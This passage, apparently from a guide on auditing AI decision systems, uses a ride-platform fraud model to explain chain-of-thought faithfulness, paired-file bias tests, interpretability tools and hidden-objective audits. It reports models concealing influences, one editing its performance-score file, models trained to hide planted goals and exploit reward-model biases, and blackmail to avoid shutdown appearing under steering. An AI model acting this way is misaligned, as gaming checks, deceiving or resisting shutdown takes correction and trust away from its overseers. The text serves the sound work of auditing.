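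A reviewer can see only the text that the operator keeps. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer, the words appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in none of its 819 final answers but in 93% of its chains of thought. Keyword searches are crude, since words such as "source" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons and the search can miss paraphrases. The gap is still large enough that an operator who stores only the final answer is probably discarding the more informative text.

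### Asking the model what influenced it

A reviewer could ask the model whether the manager's note affected its verdict. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this kind of follow-up question with 11 models. Without special instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of trials. He interprets this as evidence that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

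That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The 20.7% includes trials in which the hint didn't change the answer, so there may have been no influence to report in those trials. The follow-up also asked about hints directly and told the model to answer honestly, which encourages it to say yes. In another part of the study, Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them before answering. With this instruction, they mentioned every real hint in the main experiment, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. The instruction also made their answers less accurate and more likely to follow the misleading hints. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

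If the written reasons from the platform's model list the manager's note as an influence, the reviewer has a lead, and running the model again without the note will show more than asking it further questions. A written statement that the note had no influence is no more reliable than a statement that it did.

### Unmentioned influences in judgements about people

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to accusations of fraud than quiz questions are. For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and proposed details that might sway a decision. Software then produced two versions of many applications, one that emphasised the detail and one that removed or reduced it. The researchers reported an unmentioned influence if the detail shifted decisions by a statistically significant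 amount and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing the detail as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application didn't.

In one example, one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model rejected one version of the application, writing that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither chain of thought cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

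Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points. The gender effects favoured women and the ethnicity effects favoured minorities, so the direction of a bias shouldn't be assumed before testing. For loans, three models also favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. A driver who answers an accusation in hurried or imperfect English might face a similar penalty, although the loan results alone can't show that.

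The researchers tested their method by giving one model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain details. The method detected 85% of these, but it can only find influences that somebody thought to test. Some of the details may be legitimate considerations that the model happened not to mention. The study uses "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

*Thought Branches* (2025) examined how a name can affect a decision without appearing in the reasoning. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, assess each résumé under four names that suggested a Black or White woman or man, with 500 chains of thought per name. They compared which kinds of sentences appeared more often for one name than another, and how much each kind affected the decision. A name could, for example, lead the model to write more about a gap in someone's experience. The gap would be real and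 the reasoning would make sense, but the model might not have mentioned the same gap under another name.

Studies disagree about whether names affect models' decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, using names associated with different races, ethnicities and Indian castes. They found little or no bias, but the models' decisions often didn't match the reasons they gave. A platform therefore can't rely on somebody else's hiring study to judge its fraud model, and has to test that model on drivers' files.

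A model's written reasons can also omit its own preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models choosing between activities rarely disclosed that they favoured one, and instead described a skewed choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness.

### Testing one detail with paired files

To find out whether drivers' names affect verdicts, the reviewer, or more likely a specialist, makes two versions of each of 1,000 stored files, one with a name common among immigrants and the other with a name common among people born in the country. The name has to change everywhere it occurs, including in email addresses and passengers' messages, while everything else stays the same. Each group needs several names, in case the model reacts to one in particular.

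Some details are harder to change on their own. Changing a driver's home district might also change which routes look reasonable, and the test would then mix the effects of prejudice and geography. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen their altered applications for such side effects, and this screening removed 42% of the details they had planned to test.

The specialist should test the model with the same instructions and settings the platform uses for real verdicts. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did, so asking for a score could reveal a small effect that yes-or-no verdicts would not show. But a model that gives scores is a different system from the one that accused the driver. The specialist can use both formats, as long as the report identifies which format produced each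 result.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs produce these verdicts:

| | Accused under the local name | Cleared under the local name |
|---|---|---|
| **Accused under the immigrant name** | 240 | 52 |
| **Cleared under the immigrant name** | 8 | 700 |

The verdict changes in 60 pairs, and in 52 of them the driver with the immigrant name is the one accused. A language model can answer differently on a second run, so some verdicts would change even if names made no difference. Those changes should go in each direction about equally often, like coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 52 to 8 would then be about one in 190 million. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used.

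The name clearly affects this system's verdicts. The difference between 292 and 248 accusations in 1,000 files is 4.4 percentage points. This estimate applies to files like the ones tested, so the specialist should draw the test files from the cases the platform normally sends to the model. A sample of unusually clear cases would make the effect look smaller.

The specialist then reads the reasoning for both versions of the 60 pairs and finds that it cites the name in three pairs, or 5%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%. In the other 57, the model accused one version, cleared the other, and gave reasons unrelated to names, such as detours or complaints. Somebody reading those reasons one file at a time could not have noticed the pattern. The platform also can't defend the system by pointing out that its written reasons almost never mention a driver's origin.

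A specialist who tests 20 details, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about one to look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted risk by the number of details, which would leave 0.25% for each of the 20. The result for names easily meets that stricter threshold.

Running 1,000 pairs of *identical* files shows how often the verdict changes by chance. If it changes in only 16 pairs, most of the 60 changes in the main test are due to the names. This comparison matters most when the changes are evenly split. With 30 in each direction, neither group would be worse off on average, but the names would still be altering far more verdicts than chance does. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) similarly found that when language models summarised résumés, changing only the name shifted some individuals' scores considerably, even where the differences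 between groups disappeared. A platform that compares only the two groups' average accusation rates would miss such effects.

### What paired files cannot show about one verdict

Suppose one of the drivers accused under an immigrant name complains. Changing the name removed 52 of the 292 accusations in the test (18%), but the probability that the name decided this driver's case depends on the other evidence in the file. The name may make no difference if the file contains a message in which the driver offers to split inflated fares with a friend, but it may matter much more than average if the evidence is evenly balanced.

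The specialist can also run this driver's own file many times with each name. Suppose the model accuses the driver in 140 of 200 runs with the real name and in 100 of 200 with the other name. Setting aside sampling error, the real name raises the chance of an accusation on this file from 50% to 70%. This is much better evidence about the driver than the average across 1,000 files, and it doesn't depend on the model's written reasons.

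Even so, nobody can tell whether the name changed the original verdict. If each run under the real name were matched with one under the other name, at least 40 of the 140 accusations would be matched with a run that cleared the driver, because only 100 runs under the other name ended in an accusation. At most 100 would be, because only 100 runs under the other name cleared the driver. The share of accusations that depended on the name is therefore between 29% and 71%, and the runs don't show which accusations those were. Storing the random seed wouldn't settle the question, because a different name changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so the same random numbers may select different words.

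Even a large effect of the name leaves open whether the detours were dishonest.

### When the reasoning has to pass through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the results so far don't justify ignoring a model's reasoning altogether. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe part of what the model did.

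Researchers tested three fairly small models and first reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of chains of thought failing the hint test. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases, so the text had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, more attempts made little difference.

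Several chains of thought are therefore more useful to a reviewer than one. If one in ten mentions the driver's nationality, the reviewer knows to test its effect with paired files. But an incomplete explanation is of little use to the driver if it omits the factor that decided the case, and nationality may have affected the judgement even if none of the ten mentions it.

Some reasoning is harder for a model to leave out of its chain of thought, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). To produce each fragment of text, most current language models pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text. A long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the one before, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. The paper adds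 that people may still not be able to understand the text, and that it may not contain all the relevant reasoning.

METR gave models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were simple, while others required a calculation. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue, METR found only three in which the text plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of the clue. A second model that read the reasoning detected clue use 99.3% of the time, and wrongly reported clue use in about 4% of honest solutions. To get enough data, METR had to use rather unnatural instructions that made the models follow the clues, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use.

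Comparing 36 detours with a list of road closures, fares and messages takes many steps. If the model did this, its chain of thought should show some of them. Reacting to a name takes hardly any steps, much like following the simple hints in the earlier experiments. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be least informative about the crude influences that a complaint of discrimination is about. Results from *MonitorBench*, a set of tests described in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), are consistent with this. A planted cue was harder to detect from the reasoning when it mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps leading up to it.

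*Monitorability* is how well someone can tell from a model's chain of thought what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness, because a chain of thought can reveal misconduct without describing the model's whole reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, although it wrote shorter chains of thought, which are generally less monitorable. Some developers have reported weaker monitorability in newer models, so the platform should repeat its tests whenever it changes model versions.

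### Checking the reasons against the file

A score of 0.83 contains no statement that a driver could contradict, whereas the model's verdict on this driver contains at least four. The reviewer can compare each with the records:

| What the model wrote | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| 36 of 200 trips had needlessly long routes | The software marked 36 trips, but 12 of them went around a closed bridge |
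| These trips were mostly at night | 15 of the 36 were at night |
| Two passengers complained about the fare | One did, and the other complained about a late pickup |
| Nothing supports the story about the bridge | The city's roadworks register confirms the closure |

None of these checks depends on whether the model's account is faithful. A justification made up of four wrong or misleading claims fails, whatever produced the verdict. If all four had been correct, the reviewer would have had some evidence against the driver, but still wouldn't know whether the model would have reached the same verdict if the driver's name had been different.

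The reviewer should also check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, since Roy and colleagues found frequent mismatches. Using a second model to look for errors can save time, but it may raise many false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for blatantly illogical steps in its own earlier answers to 69 questions. The model flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed such an error, and 40 others.

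After the reviewer corrects the errors in the driver's file, the platform can run the model on it several more times. If the accusations stop, at least one of the corrected facts affected the verdict. If the model keeps accusing the driver but gives new reasons, the accusation probably didn't depend on the mistakes in its first explanation, and the reviewer needs to test the other details in the file.

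## Looking for what the model has learned to pursue

Rerunning the warehouse model with a different address can show that the employee's address decided her score, but not what the model has learned to look for. A reviewer needs to know what it looks for to protect the next person it flags.

A system's motive can mean several things. The *training target* is the outcome that the developers chose, which should be in their records. A *learned proxy* is a pattern that matched the target in past cases and that the model follows even where the two differ. Reviewers can test for one by running the model on such cases. An *internal goal* is a state inside the model that represents some outcome and steers the output towards it. Finding one requires access to the model's internals, and the clearest evidence so far comes from models in which researchers had planted a goal.

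### What the label recorded

The platform says its model detects fraud. To check this, the reviewer needs the code or instructions used to label past drivers "fraud". The label might record proven fraud, a closed account, or a refund the platform paid to a passenger. If it records refunds, the model predicts refunds, and a driver whose passengers complain readily will score higher than one who drives the same way with more patient passengers.

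One label can also cover several of these events. Suppose the training data contained 500 drivers labelled "fraud", 140 of them after an investigation and 360 because a refund went through automatically. Then 72% of the model's examples of fraud would come from refunds that nobody had examined. The reviewer could read 50 of those 360 files, picked at random, to estimate roughly how many of the drivers had done anything wrong.

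Training settings also affect the score. Developers who want to avoid missing fraud may count each fraudulent example several times. If they count each one five times, a model like the platform's learns odds about five times too high. A driver with an even chance of carrying the label (odds of 1 to 1) then gets odds of 5 to 1, a score of 0.83. The documents should state this weighting, but nobody could detect it from the score alone.

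After training a language model to continue text, its developer usually adjusts it to produce answers that earn high ratings, either from people or from a *reward model*, a program trained to imitate people's ratings. The platform adds only the instruction to assess whether the driver manipulated fares. It can show the reviewer that instruction, but it normally has no record of what the raters preferred. If they preferred firm conclusions to answers like "the file does not settle this", that preference could carry over to the model's verdicts on drivers.

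Even perfect documents show only what the model was trained to predict. The warehouse could have limited its time-fraud labels to proven cases and still ended up with a model that relies on home addresses.

### Cases on which two targets disagree

Suppose the platform wants to know whether its model follows proven fraud or refunds. It has 10,000 past cases that investigators looked into properly. In 9,800 of them the two targets agree, because either the driver cheated and the passenger got a refund, or neither happened. The model's verdicts on these cases can't show which target it follows, however accurate they are. Only the other 200 can:

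| | Cases | Model flags the driver | Model clears the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund but no fraud | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Fraud but no refund | 80 | 12 | 68 |

The verdicts match refunds in 164 of the 200 cases (82%) and fraud in only 36 (18%). If the model is also right in 98% of the cases where the targets agree, its overall accuracy is 97.7% at predicting refunds and 96.4% at detecting fraud. A developer who saw only the second figure would probably be satisfied.

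The result is strong evidence that the model doesn't follow proven fraud, but it doesn't prove that the model follows refunds. Most passengers who got a refund had complained first, so a model that follows complaints might produce much the same table. Telling the two apart would require cases with a complaint but no refund. As with paired files, the test covers only explanations that somebody has thought of. The 80 cases of fraud without a refund are also hard to collect, because platforms seldom investigate drivers nobody has complained about.

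The test cases also have to resemble real ones, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) found with hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. With only this context, the models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

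With these details, Mistral Small's gap widened from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on the careers page of Meta, one of the companies, was the cause, but removing it made little difference. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written reasons, even for 63 résumés on which this signal had reversed a decision.

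An employer who had tested the bare version would have concluded that the system ignored race. Testing a fraud model on tidied-up files could mislead a platform in the same way.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes a file, each of its layers represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Specialists have several ways of reading these. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates from the activations whether some fact holds:

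p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as the platform's fraud score, with activations in place of detours and cancellations. To build a probe for "the passenger got a refund", a specialist runs the model on perhaps 2,000 files, half of them with a refund, and records the activations at one layer. She then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the files with a refund and close to 0 for the others, and checks the probe on new files.

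With only three activations, h might be (2, −1, 0.5), w might be (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b might be −0.6. The products add up to 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.6. Adding b gives 1.0, so p is 0.73, which favours a refund.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, which is to be expected when the model has just processed a file that mentions a refund. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can also recover information the model never uses. A probe also tests only for the information the specialist chose to look for.

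A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need anyone to choose the fact in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, each f is the strength of that feature at this point in the text, and c is a constant. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero. A person or another model then looks at the texts in which each feature is strongest and names it. If these are refund notices and apologies from customer service, the feature might be named "refunds", although it may respond to any message about money owed.

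Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a tool that produces a list of words instead. They call it the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged this over 1,000 sample texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which they apply to the activations from a new text:

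lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's table for turning its final activations into a score for every possible fragment, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The fragments at the top of the list are the ones that such activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. They may not appear in the text the model actually writes.

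The researchers applied the lens to tests that Anthropic had run on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that stored the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared as it wrote the sentence in which it decided on the edit. A comparable trace from the platform's model might interest a reviewer far more than its verdict. But the words the lens shows could be a by-product that played no part in the decision.

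### Changing the internal state

The way to find out is to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. If u is the direction that represents refunds, scaled to length 1, a specialist can remove it like this:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Adding a multiple of u amplifies it instead. If the model accuses just as many drivers after the removal, its verdicts probably didn't depend on that direction, though the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If the accusations drop, the specialist should also remove an unrelated direction of similar strength, because any interference can disrupt a model. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison when they disabled a small set of components that relay information between parts of a text. The model's rate of reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not lower it.

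Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, describes an experiment in which changing a model's internal pattern for a language affected some of its answers but not others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A specialist who removes the refund direction therefore has to check whether the verdict itself changes, because the model's answers to questions about the file could change even if the verdict had not depended on refunds.

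Karvonen and Marks used an intervention to remove the racial gap in hiring. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about one group and for texts about the other, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to get a direction u. They then moved every list of activations to the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

If texts about White candidates average 3 on the direction and texts about Black candidates average 1, the midpoint m is 2. Every résumé's value on the direction is then set to 2, including one that measured 3.4, and the rest of the activations stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

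They tested this on four models with public weights. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, so the change did little damage to most of them. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the method also worked on résumés in which the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network.

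This is good evidence that something connected with race influenced the decisions inside these models. It doesn't show that the models had the goal of hiring more Black candidates, because many influences aren't goals. Direct sunlight makes a thermometer read too high, for example, but the thermometer has no goal of reporting warm weather.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to finding an internal goal when they trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a short ethical reflection whenever somebody interrupted its work and asked for one. On tasks without interruptions, its average score for dishonesty about fabricated material fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honestly" and "truth" before the model answered. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained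 version at 0.25, so most of the improvement evidently depended on the representations of honesty. In a second test, which used role-play scenarios, the removal reversed only part of the improvement, so the training had also changed something other than these representations.

### Searching for a planted goal

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer usually doesn't. Researchers test how well a search works without that knowledge by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking other people to discover it.

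In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model on the idea that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that there were 52 biases, and that not every team of auditors found the model's hidden objective, even after tens of hours of work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams identified it.

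Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with their lens. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the top 25 words in the layers they studied, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they chose which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen them listed alongside "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have ignored them.

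They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer. These words had already appeared earlier in training, when the model had learned from documents describing such cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it. So they may partly reflect a subject that training had made prominent, and not only an intention to deceive. The same doubt would apply to a fraud model, in which "fraud" should be prominent whatever the model's aim.

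*AuditBench* tests the search on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models in total. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then submitting ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right, and ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tools.

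| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus an adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| The same, plus many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same, plus messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| The same, plus many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

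The three best methods work from outside the model. They succeed partly because they take the model out of the ordinary conversation in which it learned to conceal the behaviour. Tools that read or alter the activations helped with some models, mainly those trained on documents. In one group, a sparse autoencoder raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation led the auditor to ask about it. Two of the outside methods reached 15 in 16 on the same task. For another behaviour, the autoencoder found directly relevant features about competitive programming, but the auditor still didn't work out what the model was doing.

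The adjustment for honesty made matters worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads. A reviewer who obtained a confession from the platform's model this way should give it very little weight. The scoring was also generous, since an auditor could submit nine false suspicions along with a correct one. A platform that acted on all ten would waste a good deal of effort.

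The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. It averaged 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A fraud model that learned from past verdicts has also learned from examples, though probably nobody trained it to hide anything. The researchers warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely in training.

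Kocher and colleagues propose a method for examining models adapted from an existing one, as a platform might do with its own past cases. They run both versions on ordinary web text. At each point, they subtract the original model's score for every possible next fragment of text from the adapted model's score, then list the fragments that most often show the largest increases. A model adapted on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. For a model with planted biases, the list contained fragments related to about a third of the biases, without a search for any particular one.

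If the platform's adapted model favoured the name of one district in text unrelated to driving, the reviewer would know to test that district with paired files. The method requires the scores that both versions of the model give to all possible fragments, but not the weights of either version.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the platform's model pursues a goal it shouldn't. A specialist searches for one and finds nothing, using a method that detects such goals 22% of the time when they exist, about the average for the hardest group in *AuditBench*. If the method never raises false alarms, the chance that the model has such a goal falls only from 10% to about 8%. With a method that succeeds 58% of the time, it falls to about 4.5%. These success rates come from behaviours planted in one open model, so nobody knows the right figure for a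 fraud model. Even so, a finding of "no hidden objective" is of little use unless the auditor also reports how often the same search finds a hidden objective when there is one.

Kocher and colleagues mention a related exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of them trained to do deliberately badly on certain tasks. The auditors had to identify which models had been trained this way and on which tasks, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

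Each tool also has its own gaps. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single fragment of text, so "lives far from the warehouse" might appear as scattered words or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads. This may happen in a model that has judged millions of drivers by the same crude pattern. They don't consider a clean reading enough evidence that a model is safe.

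A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the remaining runs it still refused on ethical grounds. A fraud model could likewise behave well only on files that look like a test.

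Most reviewers will never get as far as these problems, because each method depends on what the operator or supplier is willing to provide:

| What the reviewer can obtain | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Label definitions and training settings | Establishing the training target |
| Verdicts on files the reviewer has chosen | Testing one possible proxy against another |
| Scores for all possible next fragments, before and after adaptation | Comparing the two versions |
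| Activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens |
| The ability to change activations | Testing whether the model uses what these tools find |

A platform that rents its model can usually supply its own records and new verdicts, but not activations. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in three commercial models without access to their internals, but demonstrated their internal correction only on models with public weights. The supplier could run the internal tests, but the reviewer would have to trust its report, as with a rerun of the score. Rival proxies are easier to test, and in *AuditBench* the methods that didn't need access to the model's internals did better than those that did.

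### One pattern of behaviour, several possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even unlimited testing from the outside would not settle what a system is aiming at. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to people watching a machine.

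Whatever produces behaviour can be modelled as a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions. If R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the behaviour, then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the values.

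Their simplest constructions can be applied to the platform's rule of suspending every driver who scores 0.80 or more:

| What the system values | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | Applies the 0.80 rule whatever the values are | Suspends at 0.80 |
| Obeying the 0.80 rule, which is worth 1 | Takes the action with the highest value | Suspends at 0.80 |
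| Breaking the 0.80 rule, since obeying it is worth −1 | Takes the action with the lowest value | Suspends at 0.80 |

These three behave identically in every case, so no further case could distinguish them. A sensible account has the same problem. If the system is trying to catch fraudsters and does so fairly well, its behaviour also fits a system that is trying to protect fraudsters but consistently chooses the wrong means.

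Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour has to contain enough information to specify it. The three accounts in the table contain very little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account, with a plausible goal and a list of the system's particular blind spots, would probably be longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed account either. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and the researchers describe this part of their argument as semi-formal.

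The problem affects the test with 200 cases, whose result fits both a model that aims at refunds and one that aims at fraud but mistakes every refund for evidence of it. The driver is wrongly suspended either way, but the remedy might differ. The developers would need a better label for the first model and better evidence about refunds for the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves answer that observers have to add assumptions they can't get from the behaviour alone. People do this constantly when they judge each other, and they often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. A reviewer can likewise reasonably assume that a system isn't systematically working against its own aim, as long as the report on the case states that assumption.

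Another reply is that reviewers of software can have evidence beyond its behaviour. Training records may show that the developers rewarded the model for predicting refunds, which makes the fraud-protecting account very implausible. Interventions can also distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same verdicts. If removing a representation of refunds stops the accusations, then refunds play some part in how the model reaches its verdicts. But deciding whether that representation is part of the goal or part of the method again requires an assumption about how the system works. The extra evidence therefore leaves fewer plausible accounts, but still more than one.

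For some purposes, it doesn't matter which account is chosen. All accounts that fit the model's behaviour exactly predict the same suspensions next month, as long as nobody changes the model.

### Whether a scoring model can have motives

Some people would object to looking for a model's motives at all. The driver's score comes from three multiplications and a few additions, and it seems absurd to ask what a formula wants. They would say that the people who chose the label and the threshold had motives, and that talking about the model's motives only distracts from theirs.

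The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential answer to objections of this kind in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, a system has goals if treating it this way reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

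By that standard, the objection is mostly right about the three-input model. Anyone with the formula can predict every score exactly, and saying that the model "wants to catch night workers" doesn't improve the predictions. The reviewer can describe the model's training target and any proxy it learned without mentioning wants.

A language model that judges whole files is a less clear case. Suppose it keeps accusing a driver after the platform has corrected each of its factual errors, and gives a new reason every time. Nobody can follow the calculation, and describing the model as working towards an accusation may predict its next answer better than any list of the facts it cites. The reviewer can test such a description by changing the file. If the model is in effect trying to agree with the manager whose note is in the file, replacing the note with one that defends the driver should reverse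 many of the verdicts. If the verdicts stay the same, the description was wrong.

Critics of Dennett reply that a description can be useful without being true. People can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but few think it wants anything. A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a successful prediction helps identify what to correct under either view. A successful prediction also doesn't shift responsibility from the people who chose the label and the threshold to the software.

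## Deciding a case whose grounds cannot be established

Suppose the ride platform bought its fraud model from a supplier that refuses to disclose the weights or to run the model on altered records. The reviewer has a score of 0.83, the driver's trip records and a complaint from the driver, who can't work until the platform decides. The reviewer can't find out whether the score depended on detours, night work or something else.

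### The argument for deciding afresh

One view is that a reviewer in this position may not rely on the score at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person who suffers a serious burden because of a judgement must be able to challenge its grounds.
2. If nobody can establish the grounds, the reviewer can only accept the output or decide the case afresh.
3. Accepting an output is not the same as reviewing it.
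4. The reviewer must therefore decide the case afresh, or drop the accusation if there is too little evidence for that.

The warehouse case supports the first premise. An employee who reads "irregular attendance patterns" will defend her attendance, but even a perfect defence will fail because the model relied on her home address. A fair objection to this premise is that she only needs to challenge the accusation. If she can prove that she never swiped in a friend, it hardly matters to her which input raised her score. But this doesn't justify relying on the score, since a reviewer who checks the camera footage is already deciding the case afresh.

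The second premise is true only if the grounds are completely hidden. A reviewer who can correct the detour figure and rerun the model has another option, even without knowing why night trips count. The argument is therefore weaker when the supplier is willing to do more testing.

Most of the serious disagreement is about the third premise. It seems obvious when a reviewer sees that 0.83 is above 0.80 and clicks "confirm". Mike (2026), a paper on Article 22 of the GDPR, similarly objects to rubber-stamping by people who have no criteria for interpreting an output or no authority to depart from it. The premise is less obvious when a reviewer has a good reason to accept the output, such as proof that the system is almost always right.

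### The passenger-data judgment

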